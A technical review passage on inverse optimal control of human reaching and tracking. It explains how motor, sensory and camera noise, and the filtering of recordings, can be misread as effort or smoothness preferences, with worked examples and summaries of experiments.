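Bruening, Courter and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed*, address the problem with added weight by also varying the demand for accuracy. They first measured the breath of eight people making 10-centimetre reaches at set speeds with different loads, to calculate which duration would use the least energy for each load. Then they let other people choose their own speed. Twelve had to stop in a round target and another twelve in a narrower one. Another 18 only had to cross a wide arc and come back, without seeing a cursor, so accuracy hardly mattered. A robot held up the load in every case, so the load made the arm harder to accelerate but no heavier to hold.

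The table shows how much longer the reaches took than reaches without a load.

| Added load | Least-energy prediction | Round target | Narrow target | Almost no accuracy demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 kg | 6.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| 2.27 kg | 10.0% | 11.2% | 9.6% | 17.5% |
| 3.64 kg | 14.0% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 23.4% |

When accuracy does not matter, q is close to zero, and so is the noise term qc². If people slowed down under a load only to avoid noise, the slowing should have mostly disappeared in the last column, but it did not. The percentages there are higher, but the size of the difference may not mean much because going out and back is a different movement from stopping at a target. In this case, an inverse method without noise would correctly attribute the slowing to effort.

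The same method would give the wrong answer if it were used to explain how long the reaches took in the first place. Without a load, people took 0.78 seconds to reach the round target, although 0.66 seconds would have used the least energy. With the narrow target they took 0.85 seconds. The arm was no heavier, so an analyst who left out noise would have to explain the extra time by overstating how unpleasant effort was.

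Bruening and colleagues accounted for these durations with a model in which people maximise reward minus energy spent, per unit of time, and slower reaches are more likely to succeed. They estimated the value of the reward from the round target and used it to predict durations for the narrow one, with errors of at most 0.04 seconds. They acknowledge that people may also have moved slowly because they valued the reward less than the model assumed.

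### How long a movement would last if only noise mattered

Slower movements have less signal-dependent noise but accumulate more constant noise, so landing points scatter least at some intermediate duration. Someone who cared only about accuracy would choose that duration.

The eyes seem to do roughly this. For a rapid eye movement of 5 degrees, *Saccadic Eye Movements Minimize the Consequences of Motor Noise* calculates that the best duration is 41.5 milliseconds, close to the actual duration. A method that assumes no noise would need some other cost to explain why the eyes don't move faster, and might well attribute this to a dislike of effort. The calculation does not rule out an effort cost, but it leaves little for one to explain.

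Wang, Xiao and colleagues got a different result for arm movements in *The duration of reaching movement is longer than predicted by minimum variance* (2016). They asked people to reach without seeing their hand, at fast, medium and slow speeds and at their preferred speed. The landing points scattered least at the medium speed, but people preferred to move more slowly than that, accepting more scatter. Wang and colleagues conclude that people minimise effort as well as the error from both kinds of noise. A method that assumes no noise would also infer a dislike of effort from these slow reaches, but it would overstate that dislike, because slowing from the fast speed to the medium speed also improves accuracy.

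However, preferred speed also depends on habit, so it is an imperfect guide to whether people avoid effort or noise. Hammerbeck, Yousif and colleagues (2013), in *Movement speed is biased by prior experience*, had people make 25-centimetre reaches within time limits of 300 to 900 milliseconds, and found that prolonged practice can change the speed people prefer. An analyst who recorded someone before and after weeks of slow practice, and used an inverse method that ignored habit, could conclude that the person had come to dislike effort more.

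### When a real effort cost passes for noise avoidance

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and take a real cost of effort for noise avoidance. Smooth reaching may be an example. Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021) found in *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements* that abrupt movements use more energy, although Harris and Wolpert's work had seemed to leave no need for a separate cost on such movements.

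It's hard to show directly that changing force quickly uses energy of its own, because faster, jerkier movements usually involve more mechanical work too. Wong and colleagues kept mechanical power constant by having ten people swing both arms back and forth at different frequencies, with smaller swings at higher frequencies. For a swing of amplitude A at frequency f, mechanical power is proportional to A²f³, so it stays constant if A is proportional to f^(−3/2). The force at the shoulder then grows only slowly with frequency, but it changes direction more often and more quickly. If the energy used for changing force in each swing is proportional to how fast the force changes, the energy used for this per second should grow as f^(5/2).

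Participants' energy use rose from 5.3 watts above resting at 0.58 swings per second to 19.0 watts at 1.36, although mechanical power stayed about the same. The increase roughly followed the predicted curve. Wong and colleagues estimate that changing the force accounted for 6 per cent of the energy at the lowest frequency and 74 per cent at the highest. They suggest this is because muscles use energy to pump calcium each time they switch on and off. They measured energy use for the whole body, so other processes may have contributed.

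They then simulated a 30-centimetre reach that minimised energy, with no cost for variability. The hand's speed followed a bell-shaped curve very similar to the curves seen in real reaches and predicted by noise avoidance.

An inverse method without noise would yield a preference for smoothness in such reaches. One that included noise but no penalty for changing force could lead to the conclusion that people care only about accuracy. The data do not rule out either interpretation, as Wong and colleagues recognise, because a movement can be smooth both to save energy and to improve accuracy. They show that abrupt movements use more energy, but not that the brain chooses smooth ones to save it.

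This ambiguity affects existing results from inverse optimal control. In the bar-touching experiment of Berret and colleagues, mechanical energy made up about 40 per cent of the inferred cost and joint smoothness about 35 per cent. Because their energy term counted only mechanical work, the smoothness term may include the energy needed to change forces quickly, the noise that abrupt commands would add, or a separate preference for smooth movement. How much each contributes cannot be determined from the fit alone.

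### The effort that remains

Some dislike of effort remains after allowing for noise, and people show it when they choose between movements as well as when they make them. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* measured how much energy people used to reach against various resistances, then let them choose which resistance to face. On average, people's choices valued effort in line with the energy it required, but individuals varied widely, with as many overvaluing it as undervaluing it. These choices help check an inferred effort weight because they do not depend on the details of how the person moves. Noise could still influence them if a stronger resistance made success less likely.

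The remaining effort term may not be the r u² of the usual models, though. Bruening and colleagues found that energy use rises almost in proportion to the mass being moved, whereas the squared force needed for the same movement rises with the square of the mass. In *What makes a reach movement effortful*, people who had to push against a constant force preferred brief movements, regardless of distance, which suggests they minded how long they pushed more than the mechanical work they did.

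An analyst who models the noise perfectly but assumes a quadratic effort cost can therefore still infer the wrong effort weight. Suppose the true cost of effort doubles when the moving mass doubles. The squared force for the same movement quadruples, so the analyst has to halve the effort weight to match, and will wrongly conclude that people mind effort less when moving a heavier mass.

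## Noise in the person's senses, read as reluctance or as a liking

People respond to where they think their hand is, which can differ from where it is. If their senses are unreliable, it makes sense to trust them only in part, and so to correct only part of an apparent error. An analyst who knows the true position may mistake these weak corrections for a dislike of effort. People also move to get a better view, and an analyst who doesn't realise this may conclude that they like the place they went to.

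### How a cautious estimate resembles a dislike of effort

Suppose that something keeps knocking the hand off its target. The displacements average zero and have a variance of 1 square centimetre, and the person knows this from experience. Their senses report each displacement with an error whose variance is 0.25, so a typical error is half a centimetre. If y is the reported displacement, the best estimate of the true one is

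x̂ = y/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8y.

Small displacements are more common than large ones, so a reading of 2 centimetres is more likely to be too high than too low. The best guess is therefore 1.6 centimetres.

The person has the same preferences as before, with an effort weight of 0.111. Their uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected cost of every command, so their gain is still 0.9. They apply this gain to their estimate, 0.8y, so the command is −0.9 × 0.8y, or −0.72y. Over many displacements of the same size x, the sensory errors average out and the mean command is −0.72x. The analyst, who knows x, finds a gain of 0.72 and computes an effort weight of 1/0.72 − 1 = 0.389, which is 3.5 times the true value.

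More generally, let p be the variance of the displacements and s the variance of the sensory error. The apparent gain g then satisfies

1/g = (1 + r/q)(1 + s/p).

An analyst who leaves out sensor noise sets the second bracket to 1 and therefore overestimates the first. Collecting more data doesn't correct this. Someone who did not mind effort at all would appear to have an effort weight of s/p, which is 0.25 here.

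If people expect a distance other than zero, their estimates shrink towards that distance instead, which can make them move too far. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, analysed data from people who threw bean bags at targets 0.9 to 3.4 metres away. One participant threw too far at the near targets and not far enough at the distant ones. In the fitted model, this happened because the participant expected a distance close to the targets' average of 2.15 metres. A dislike of effort could explain the short throws but not the long ones, because overshooting takes extra effort. An analyst who had recorded only throws at distant targets would not see the long throws that count against this explanation.

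### When averaging removes the bias

Suppose now that the person's starting distance varies from trial to trial, with an average of 10 centimetres and a variance of 1. The person knows the average but has to sense the distance on each trial. Their estimates shrink towards 10. When the hand starts 11 centimetres away, they estimate 10.8 on average and command a move of 9.72. When it starts 9 centimetres away, they estimate 9.2 and command 8.28.

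Over all trials, the mean distance is 10 centimetres and the mean command is 9, which gives the correct gain of 0.9. But a difference of 2 centimetres in the starting distance changes the command by only 1.44, so an analyst who compares individual trials finds a gain of 0.72. Two analysts with the same recordings can therefore report effort weights of 0.111 and 0.389.

Karg and colleagues' result for averages in LQG control protects the first analyst, but it holds only if the person's initial estimate is right on average. If the estimate is wrong on average, their equations imply that each step multiplies the average error by A − KH, where H specifies which parts of the state the person senses. The error fades at a rate that depends on the filter gain K, which depends on the sensory noise, and it affects the average movement while it lasts.

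Experimenters often create such an error on purpose. They shift the hand or the cursor without warning and average the trials with the same shift. The person didn't know about the shift, so their estimate starts wrong in the same direction every time, and the average correction is too weak. Averaging is safe only over trials the person could not have told apart beforehand. The dynamics must also be linear, because otherwise even constant noise can change the average movement.

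### Two people an analyst can't tell apart

The scatter of the movements may not reveal sensor noise at all if each recording contains a single correction. For example, two people, Anna and Ben, might each correct a displacement once and remember nothing of earlier ones. Anna has the noisy senses and the gain of 0.9 described above, and her muscles carry out commands exactly. Ben sees every displacement accurately but minds effort more, so his gain is 0.72. His muscles add execution noise with a constant variance of 0.13.

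For a displacement x, Anna's corrections average −0.72x. Her commands multiply each sensory error by 0.72, so the corrections have a variance of 0.72² × 0.25, or 0.13. Ben's corrections also average −0.72x and have a variance of 0.13. If all the noise is Gaussian, the two people produce exactly the same distribution of movements, and no amount of such data will show which of them has the effort weight of 0.111 and which has 0.389. The same recordings also fit people in between:

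| Variance of sensory error | Variance of execution noise | Gain | Effort weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Ben) | 0.130 | 0.720 | 0.389 |
| 0.10 | 0.078 | 0.792 | 0.263 |
| 0.20 | 0.026 | 0.864 | 0.157 |
| 0.25 (Anna) | 0 | 0.900 | 0.111 |

A sensory error with a variance above 0.25 would produce more scatter than the analyst observes, so the effort weight must lie between 0.111 and 0.389. This range is wide, but reporting it conveys the uncertainty more accurately than reporting either number alone.

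A second correction distinguishes Anna from Ben if people remember the first. After one look, the variance of Anna's uncertainty about the position falls from 1 to 0.2. She can predict where her command will take the hand, so she gives the next reading a weight of only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.25) = 0.44, compared with 0.8 for the first. On average, her second correction covers 42 per cent of the remaining distance. Ben has no reason to change and again corrects 72 per cent.

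Longer movements do not always reveal the sensor noise, however. Karg and colleagues fitted a model to the exact means and variances of the hand's position and velocity in a simulated reach. The fit was almost perfect, but one of the inferred sensor noises was about 23 times its true value. They explain that the simulated person's own filtering compensates for noisy senses, so the noise has little effect on the movement. The effort weights were still within about 5 per cent of their true values, once each direction of movement had its own scale. An analyst who wants only the cost weights may therefore be able to accept a poor estimate of the sensor noise, at least when that noise barely affects the movement.

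### Blurring the target

An experimenter can also break the tie by making the target harder to see. Suppose that blurring the target adds a known 0.75 to the variance of the sensory error, and that people take this into account. Anna's apparent gain falls from 0.72 to 0.45 and Ben's from 0.72 to 0.41. With displacements of variance 1, the formula for g gives the true gain as

L = 0.75/(1/g₂ − 1/g₁),

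where g₁ and g₂ are the apparent gains before and after blurring. This yields 0.9 for Anna and 0.72 for Ben. But the analyst has to tell 0.45 from 0.41, which may take many trials, and has to know how much variation in the displacements people expect.

Straub and colleagues tested this remedy in simulations of a task in which people try to produce a given distance. The noise grew with the distance, and the cost was β times the squared error plus 1 − β times the squared response, which represents effort. The optimal intended response is proportional to βμ₀^w, where μ₀ is the typical distance the person expects and w is the weight they give to that expectation. With a single level of sensory noise, responses depend on β and μ₀ only through this product. If w is 0.5, someone with β = 0.9 who expects a distance of 1.5 responds almost exactly like someone who doesn't mind effort at all (β = 1)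 but expects 1.2.

A clearer view lowers w but does not change β. At the lower of the two noise levels in the simulation, w is 0.2, and the second person would respond about 6.5 per cent further than the first. Straub and colleagues recovered both the effort weight and the expected distance with good precision from 45 trials at each level. With 90 trials at either level alone, both estimates were less certain, and a higher value of one could offset a lower value of the other.

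The same difficulty arises in perception. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warned that different combinations of expectations, sensory noise and cost functions can produce indistinguishable behaviour. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, are more optimistic. They show that an analyst who knows the cost function can in principle recover the expectations, and that one who doesn't can still separate the cost function from the expectations by using several levels of noise.

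People respond to blur roughly as the theory predicts. In *Bayesian Integration and Non-Linear Feedback Control in a Full-Body Motor Task* (Stevenson, Fernandes and colleagues, 2009), ten people stood on a balance board and leaned to keep a drifting cursor near the middle of a screen. They saw the cursor only as a flickering cloud of dots with a spread of 3.5, 7 or 14 centimetres. They responded to disturbances more slowly as the cloud widened, and most strongly when it was narrowest. An analyst who assumed accurate senses and fitted each condition separately could conclude that people became lazier as the cloud widened, although the board and the rewards stayed the same. Stevenson and colleagues instead fitted a single effort weight for all three clouds and a separate sensory uncertainty for each.

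In their experiment, people's leaning levelled off when the cursor was far away or moving fast, perhaps because they didn't want to fall off the board. The usual model's quadratic effort cost doesn't produce this levelling off, so even an analyst who models people's senses correctly may not find one effort weight that fits both small and large corrections.

Uncertainty about a target can also make a real effort cost matter more. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2017), 16 people placed a fingertip at the balance point of a drawn dumbbell. This was the middle of the bar when the two discs were equal, but people had to estimate it when the discs were unequal. On some trials the experimenters secretly shifted the cursor that showed the finger's position, by up to about 2 centimetres, then gave people three seconds to correct. People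 corrected the shift fully when the discs were equal, but only partly when they were unequal.

Acerbi and colleagues attribute this to a small cost of adjusting. The score was highest at the balance point and fell to zero about a centimetre away, so people who weren't sure where that point was had less to gain from a precise correction. The scoring rule implies that uncertainty with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres would make the expected score about a third as sharply peaked as it would be under certainty. Uncertainty raises a quadratic cost equally for every command, so it would not reduce the gain from a precise correction. An analyst who assumed a quadratic cost would therefore infer an effort weight nearly three times as high for the unequal discs as for the equal ones, even if adjusting was equally tiresome for both.

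*Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching Revealed by Dynamic Multisensory Integration* found that people's corrections matched the predictions of a model that weighs vision by its reliability, but that their feedback gains also changed with movement speed. If blurring the target makes people slow down, an analyst cannot assume that their true gain has stayed the same.

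### A detour towards the light

Sensor noise can also change where people go. If they can see better in some places than in others, a detour to get a better view may be worthwhile. In LQG control, sensor noise gives them no reason to take such a detour, because their estimate is equally precise wherever they are.

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, studied this with a standard test called the light-dark domain. A simulated agent moves around a two-dimensional room with a light at horizontal position 5, and it should be at a target at the last of 50 time steps. The agent senses its position with an error whose standard deviation is σ times its horizontal distance from the light. Its cost is the squared distance from the target at the end, plus, at each earlier step,

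½u² + c(x₁ − 5)²,

where x₁ is the horizontal position. The first term is effort. The number c measures a liking for the light: if it is positive, the agent pays a cost for being anywhere else.

Straub and colleagues set c to 0 and σ to 0.2, so the agent had no liking for the light but saw better near it. It first moved towards the light, away from the target, and then turned back. To estimate roughly why, suppose the agent's initial uncertainty has a variance of 1 in each direction. One look from 5 units away from the light reduces the variance to 0.5, and one from 1 unit away reduces it to 0.04. The final cost is a squared distance, so the better view is worth up to 0.46 in extra effort in each direction.

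They simulated 100 trajectories and used two methods to infer the target, the liking c and the sensor noise σ. The baseline was a maximum entropy method that doesn't model the agent's uncertainty about its position. The other method tracks what the agent probably believes at each step. It extends Schultheis and colleagues' approach for linear systems to nonlinear ones. Both methods found the target. The belief-tracking method also recovered c and σ approximately. The baseline got σ wrong and attributed the detour to a liking for the right-hand side of the room. An agent that knew exactly where it was would have gained nothing from the detour, so a liking was the only explanation the baseline allowed.

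This is a clear example of sensor noise being mistaken for a preference, but it doesn't show how common the mistake is. Straub and colleagues also compared the two methods on 100 other sets of parameters, with 50 trajectories for each. On these sets, the methods estimated c about equally well, and the baseline located the target more precisely. The baseline failed only at estimating the sensor noise. The agent had some liking for the light in every set, with c between 0.01 and 1, so this comparison doesn't test how often the baseline infers a liking when the agent has none.

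The better method also had an advantage, because the simulated agent planned exactly as the method assumed. In a further simulation, an agent that ignored its own uncertainty when planning went to the light only if it liked the light. An agent that planned for its uncertainty took nearly the same path whether or not it liked the light. The same detour can therefore come from a wish to see better or from a liking for the light, and an analyst who wrongly assumes that people plan ahead to see better could overlook a real preference.

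### When effort passes for poor eyesight

Perception researchers, who want to know how noisy people's senses are, can make the opposite mistake by leaving out people's reluctance to exert effort. In the running example, such a researcher assumes a true gain of 1 and attributes the whole shortfall to the senses. From an apparent gain of 0.72, they compute a sensory variance of 1/0.72 − 1, or 0.389, instead of 0.25. The first analyst reported the same 0.389 as an effort weight.

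Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, examined this problem in a tracking task. In an earlier experiment, three people had used a computer mouse to follow a blurry blob that wandered at random across a noisy background. The blob came in six widths, and the wider ones were fainter. They had also taken a conventional test of how well they could judge the blob's position, in which they only had to choose between two answers. Tracking is much quicker, but the earlier analysis of the tracking data had made people's senses look considerably noisier than the conventional test did.

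That analysis had used a Kalman filter, the best way to estimate a moving position from noisy readings when the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. It assumes that the cursor is where the person thinks the blob is, so if someone follows the blob slowly to save effort, the analyst will conclude that they see it poorly. Straub and Rothkopf compared this model with three others, each extending the one before. The first added noise in people's actions and in their sense of where the cursor was. The second added a penalty for effort, and the third allowed for mistaken beliefs about how the blob moved.

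They first tested the models on simulated data, where they knew the true sensor noise. Both models without an effort cost overestimated it, and the Kalman filter, which also lacked action noise, overestimated it more. For the human data, they let sensor noise vary with blob width but assumed effort cost and action noise stayed the same. As in the blurring experiment, a fainter blob changes what people can see but should not change how much they mind moving the mouse.

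The fullest model fitted all three people far better than the Kalman filter did. Its estimates of sensor noise were also closer to the conventional test's, but excluding the faintest blob, they were still 2.39 times as high on average, compared with 3.46 times for the Kalman filter. The paper originally reported ratios of 1.20 and 1.73, but Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, explain that their code had multiplied the test results by √2 instead of dividing them. The correction leaves the ranking of the models unchanged but makes the remaining gap much larger. Allowing for effort, action noise and mistaken beliefs removed some of the excess, and something else must account for the rest.

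Part of the improvement may have come from modelling people's beliefs. According to the fullest model, two of the three people acted as though the blob had a velocity that carried it onwards, when it actually moved at random. This belief makes people overshoot and then correct themselves, which an analyst could mistake for noise or an odd preference.

For the faintest blob, the ratios rose to 4.40 and 5.87. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up following a blob they could still see, which would mean the effort cost was not the same for every width. The analysis allowed only the sensor noise to vary, so any such loss of motivation would have raised the estimate of that noise.

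## Measurement noise and filtering, read as weights on effort and smoothness

Camera errors can change the preferences that an analyst infers from a movement, even though they don't affect the movement itself. People may seem to mind effort more or less than they do, depending on how the analyst estimates their motor commands. They may also seem to care too little or too much about smoothness, depending on how heavily the analyst filters the recording.

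### The same error can hide a correction or imitate one

Suppose again that something keeps knocking the hand off its target, by displacements x that average zero and have a variance of 1 square centimetre. The person sees x exactly and commands u = −0.9x, so the true effort weight is 0.111 when q = 1. The camera records y = x + m, where the error m averages zero and has a variance of 0.1 square centimetres, so a typical error is about 3 millimetres.

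If the analyst knows the commands exactly, for instance because the person steers with a joystick that logs them, the analyst can estimate the gain by regressing the commands on the recorded positions. The slope is the covariance of the command and the recorded position divided by the variance of the recorded position. The camera's error is unrelated to the command, so the covariance is still −0.9, but the error raises the variance of the recorded position to 1.1. The estimated gain is then 0.9/1.1 = 0.818, and the estimated effort weight is 1/0.818 − 1 = 0.222, twice the true value. A better camera would remove this bias. Noise in the person's senses lowers the apparent gain by the same formula, but in that case the person really does correct less.

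Usually nobody has logged the commands, and the analyst uses the distance the hand moved between two recordings. If the muscles carry out the command exactly, the hand ends at 0.1x and the camera records 0.1x + m′, where m′ is a new error. The apparent command is then

y(t + 1) − y(t) = −0.9x + m′ − m.

The first error, m, now appears in both the position and the command, with opposite signs. This changes the covariance by −0.1, to −1. The estimated gain is 1/1.1 = 0.909, and the estimated effort weight is 0.100, slightly below the true value.

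A single reading shows why the two biases have opposite signs. Suppose the hand is 1 centimetre from the target, but the camera reads 1.3. The person moves 0.9 centimetres, or 90 per cent of the distance, and the camera correctly reads the remaining 0.1. An analyst who has the logged command calculates a correction of 0.9 out of 1.3, or 69 per cent. An analyst who subtracts the second reading from the first calculates 1.2 out of 1.3, or 92 per cent. A first reading of 0.7 would have the opposite effects, but the errors do not cancel out over many trials because large readings, which have the most influence on the regression line, are more often too high than too low, as with the person's own senses.

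More generally, let p be the variance of the positions and s the variance of the camera's errors. With logged commands, the apparent gain is Lp/(p + s), a weighted average of the true gain L and 0. With differences, it is (Lp + s)/(p + s), a weighted average of L and 1. A hand that never moved would then seem to correct 9 per cent of its error.

The formula for differences assumes that successive camera errors are uncorrelated. If a marker has slipped along the skin, both readings contain the same error, which cancels out of the difference but not the position. The analyst then has the right command but the wrong position, as with the joystick, so the gain falls back to 0.818. Smoothing the positions before taking differences has a similar effect because it makes successive errors more alike. If successive errors have a correlation of ρ, the gain is [0.9 + 0.1(1 − ρ)]/1.1. The table keeps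 the error variance at 0.1, although smoothing would also reduce it.

| How the analyst gets the command | Apparent gain | Inferred effort weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logged exactly | 0.818 | 0.222 |
| Difference of positions, unrelated errors | 0.909 | 0.100 |
| Difference of positions, correlation of 0.5 | 0.864 | 0.158 |
| Difference of positions, identical errors | 0.818 | 0.222 |

In this example the biases cancel only at a correlation of 0.1, so they are unlikely to cancel by chance. More trials do not remove the bias from a regression. Averages are safer because the camera's errors average to zero. If the hand starts about 10 centimetres away each time, dividing the mean move by the mean distance gives the correct gain. Repeated or long recordings can also reveal how large the errors are, and errors-in-variables methods can then correct the regression.

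### Misses that seem to correct themselves

Movement scientists measure how people learn from their misses with the regression on differences, which compares each miss with the change in landing position on the next attempt. Blustein, Shehata and colleagues (2021), in *An analytical method reduces noise bias in motor adaptation analysis*, show that motor noise biases the result. The random part of a miss does not carry over to the next attempt, so a bad miss will usually precede a better attempt even if the person doesn't correct for it, and the regression counts the improvement as a correction.

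Twenty-six people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target, 100 times at each of three noise levels. They saw only where the cursor landed, and the experimenters added no noise, a little or a lot to that landing point. Someone who knows that their movements are noisy should correct less after each miss, because the miss is weaker evidence about their aim. The usual regression showed no significant difference in how much people corrected across the three conditions. After the experimenters subtracted the noise they had added, they found that people corrected less as the noise grew.

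An experimenter outside the laboratory doesn't know the noise on each trial, so Blustein and colleagues propose a formula that needs only its variance, Q:

[cov(next position, current position) − var(current position) + Q] / var(current position).

Its estimates closely followed those based on the known noise. Applied to the camera example, it gives (0.1 − 1.1 + 0.1)/1.1 = −0.818. This removes the false correction, but the gain is still too weak because the camera's error is still in the denominator. This matters less for motor noise, since the person sees the noisy landing point and responds to it. For recording error, the analyst must also subtract the variance from the denominator, which gives the correct answer, −0.9/1 = −0.9.

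In the unadjusted estimates from an earlier experiment (Blustein, Shehata and colleagues, 2018, *Conventional analysis of trial-by-trial adaptation is biased*), one of the 12 participants seemed to correct 69 per cent of each miss in the early trials and 111 per cent in the later ones. By the formula of the running example, the second figure implies a negative effort weight, which is a strange result. The paper attributes the difference between early and late trials to learning, because people were still working out how sensitive the mouse was at first.

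Motor noise can explain an estimated correction above 100 per cent even if the person has no preference for effort. If someone shifts their aim by a fraction a of every miss, and motor noise is the only source of misses, the regression gives a correction of 1 + a/2. A person who corrects 20 per cent of each miss will therefore seem to correct 110 per cent. Simulations in *Joint speed feedback improves myoelectric prosthesis adaptation after perturbed reaches* also showed that motor noise pushes the estimate towards perfect correction. Recording error alone cannot push the expected gain above 1 when the true gain is below 1, because the expected gain is an average of the true gain and 1.

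### Why a raw recording looks jerky

Errors too small to matter for position can swamp the jerk. To calculate jerk, an analyst takes differences between successive positions three times and divides by the cube of the sampling interval, Δ:

jerk = (y₃ − 3y₂ + 3y₁ − y₀)/Δ³.

If the camera's errors are independent with variance σ², the variance of the false jerk is (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)σ²/Δ⁶, or 20σ²/Δ⁶. With σ at 0.1 millimetres and a sampling interval Δ of 10 milliseconds, the false jerk has a standard deviation of about 447 m/s³.

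The true jerk of a reach is much smaller. A minimum-jerk reach, the smoothest possible for a given distance D and duration T, has a peak jerk of 60D/T³, or 83 m/s³ for 30 centimetres in 0.6 seconds. The table compares the noise with the true movement at each stage.

| Quantity | Standard deviation of the noise | Peak of the true reach |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.014 m/s | 0.94 m/s |
| Acceleration | 2.4 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
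| Jerk | 447 m/s³ | 83 m/s³ |

A cost function usually contains the square of the jerk, which magnifies the error. Averaged over the reach, the squared jerk in the raw recording is about 145 times its true value. An analyst who treated this value as real would conclude that the person hardly minded jerk. A faster camera makes the error larger unless it is also more precise, because halving the sampling interval multiplies the false jerk by eight.

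Researchers who measure smoothness in patients also face this problem. *On the analysis of movement smoothness* rates two standard jerk measures as unreliable under measurement noise and proposes a measure based on the frequencies in the movement's speed instead. Other studies first filter the recording to keep slow changes and suppress fast ones. *Unsupervised IMU-based evaluation of at-home exercise programmes*, which used wearable motion sensors, and *Comparison of Various Smoothness Metrics for Upper Limb Movements*, which tracked a marker on the hand, both applied a second-order Butterworth filter with a cutoff of 6 hertz.

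### What the filter adds to the smoothness weight

For the 30-centimetre reach, running a filter of this kind forwards and then backwards, to avoid a delay, cuts the false jerk from 447 m/s³ to between 1 and 2 m/s³. It also removes about a fifth of the reach's own squared jerk, because the jerk of a minimum-jerk reach changes abruptly at the start and end, even though its speed changes smoothly. The filtered movement therefore looks somewhat smoother than the real one.

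A simple task shows how this affects the weights. A person copies a moving target's path, d, with their hand, x, and minimises the total over time of

(x − d)² + w × acceleration²,

where w is the smoothness weight. Any path is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and over a long recording the person's best response to each wave is independent of the others. At a frequency of f cycles per second, the acceleration is (2πf)² times as large as the position, so the best copy of a wave has

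1/(1 + w(2πf)⁴)

times its original size. This is the gain of the running example, 1/(1 + r), with w(2πf)⁴ in place of r. Someone who dislikes acceleration copies the slow waves faithfully and the fast ones only weakly.

Filtering a recording can also have the same effect as a preference for smoothness. A second-order Butterworth filter with cutoff f_c, run in both directions, multiplies each frequency component by 1/(1 + (f/f_c)⁴). This equals the gain of a person with smoothness weight w = 1/(2πf_c)⁴. Filtered recordings of people who don't mind acceleration at all are therefore identical to unfiltered recordings of people with that weight. If people do mind acceleration, the filter adds about the same amount to their true weight, at least at low frequencies. Signal-dependent noise similarly adds a fixed amount to everyone's effort weight.

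How much filtering raises the inferred smoothness weight depends on how fast the person can move. If someone dislikes acceleration enough to copy 2-hertz waves at half their size, a 6-hertz filter raises the weight by about 1 per cent and a 3-hertz filter raises it by 20 per cent. For someone whose copies don't shrink to half size until the waves reach 5 hertz, even the 6-hertz filter raises it by 48 per cent. An analyst who uses the same filter for both people will therefore underestimate how much they differ.

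A third-order Butterworth filter run forward and backward multiplies the amplitude at each frequency f by 1/(1 + (f/f_c)⁶), exactly the factor that a penalty on jerk would produce. The order of the filter could therefore partly determine whether people appear to avoid acceleration or jerk.

### Added noise in simulated movements

The copying task also suggests which inverse methods need a filter. Suppose that w(2πf)⁴ is 0.111 at a single frequency, and that the camera's noise has a tenth of the power of the movement. An optimality-residual method estimates w(2πf)⁴ as the number a that brings x − d + ax closest to zero. Because the noisy x appears in both x − d and ax, the estimate falls to (0.111 − 0.1)/1.1, or 0.010, and the method misses nearly all of the person's preference for smoothness. More data will not correct this error. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon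 discounted nonlinear systems* cites the general result that minimising the violation of the KKT conditions on noisy data gives inconsistent estimates.

In a trajectory-fitting method, the analyst compares the recorded x with the predicted d/(1 + a). The noise affects only the recording, so it averages out and the estimate converges to 0.111. Filtering would introduce a bias. The noise can also bias the estimate if the analyst computes the prediction from noisy data, for example by starting each simulated movement at the recorded position.

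Simulations with known weights agree with this contrast. Colombel (2022), in *Analyse du mouvement humain pour l'assistance à la personne*, tested an optimality-residual method on ten movements of a simulated two-joint arm. When the angles, velocities and accelerations each received separate noise of the same size, the method failed at standard deviations of between 0.03 and 0.3, depending on the movement, or about 2 to 18 degrees for the angles. When only the angles received noise and the velocities and accelerations came from differentiating them, as with a real camera, the method failed at much lower noise levels. Half of the movements still gave usable weights at 0.06 degrees, but most of those failed at about 0.2 degrees.

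The first kind of noise makes the data inconsistent, since the velocities no longer match the changes in angle. The second kind keeps the data consistent but inflates the accelerations, and therefore the torques and jerks in the cost. Colombel concludes that accurate derivatives matter more than consistent data, that filtering is essential, and that the Kinect, a consumer depth camera, is too noisy for this method. Noise often leaves the optimality conditions with no exact solution, or with one that contains negative weights, and the thesis suggests reporting no weights in those cases.

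Trajectory fitting tolerated far more noise. Bečanović and colleagues simulated a 1.2-second reach and added noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees to its joint angles. They used a faster version of trajectory fitting that gives the same answers, and few of the noise levels caused large errors in the weights. In some cases, though, the weights were inaccurate even though the fitted movement was close to the true one. The joint velocity and jerk terms have similar effects on the reach, so a wrong mix of the two could fit the noisy data slightly better than the right one. Colombel similarly found that errors in the movement and errors in the weights were not correlated. This is a problem for trajectory fitting because its only built-in check is the distance between the fitted and observed movements.

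In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021) simulated a walker that minimised a mix of hip torque, knee torque and changes in torque. They added noise of 5 per cent of each signal's range to the recording, and in other tests gave the analyst the wrong leg mass, the wrong walking speed or three irrelevant costs. Of these four conditions, noise caused the smallest error in the weights but the largest error in the reproduced movement. Their method compares the recording with physically possible movements, and they think this smooths out the noise. But they added the noise to each signal separately instead of differentiating it, which Colombel's results suggest is a milder test. They also warn that flaws in a recording can still be "mistaken for preference" if one of the costs can explain them.

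### What is missing for human movement

These tests use simulated movements because nobody knows a person's true weights. Analysts could still filter the same human recordings in several ways and report how the estimated weights change, but no published study appears to do this. The effects of filtering described here therefore come from simple models, and their size in real experiments is uncertain.

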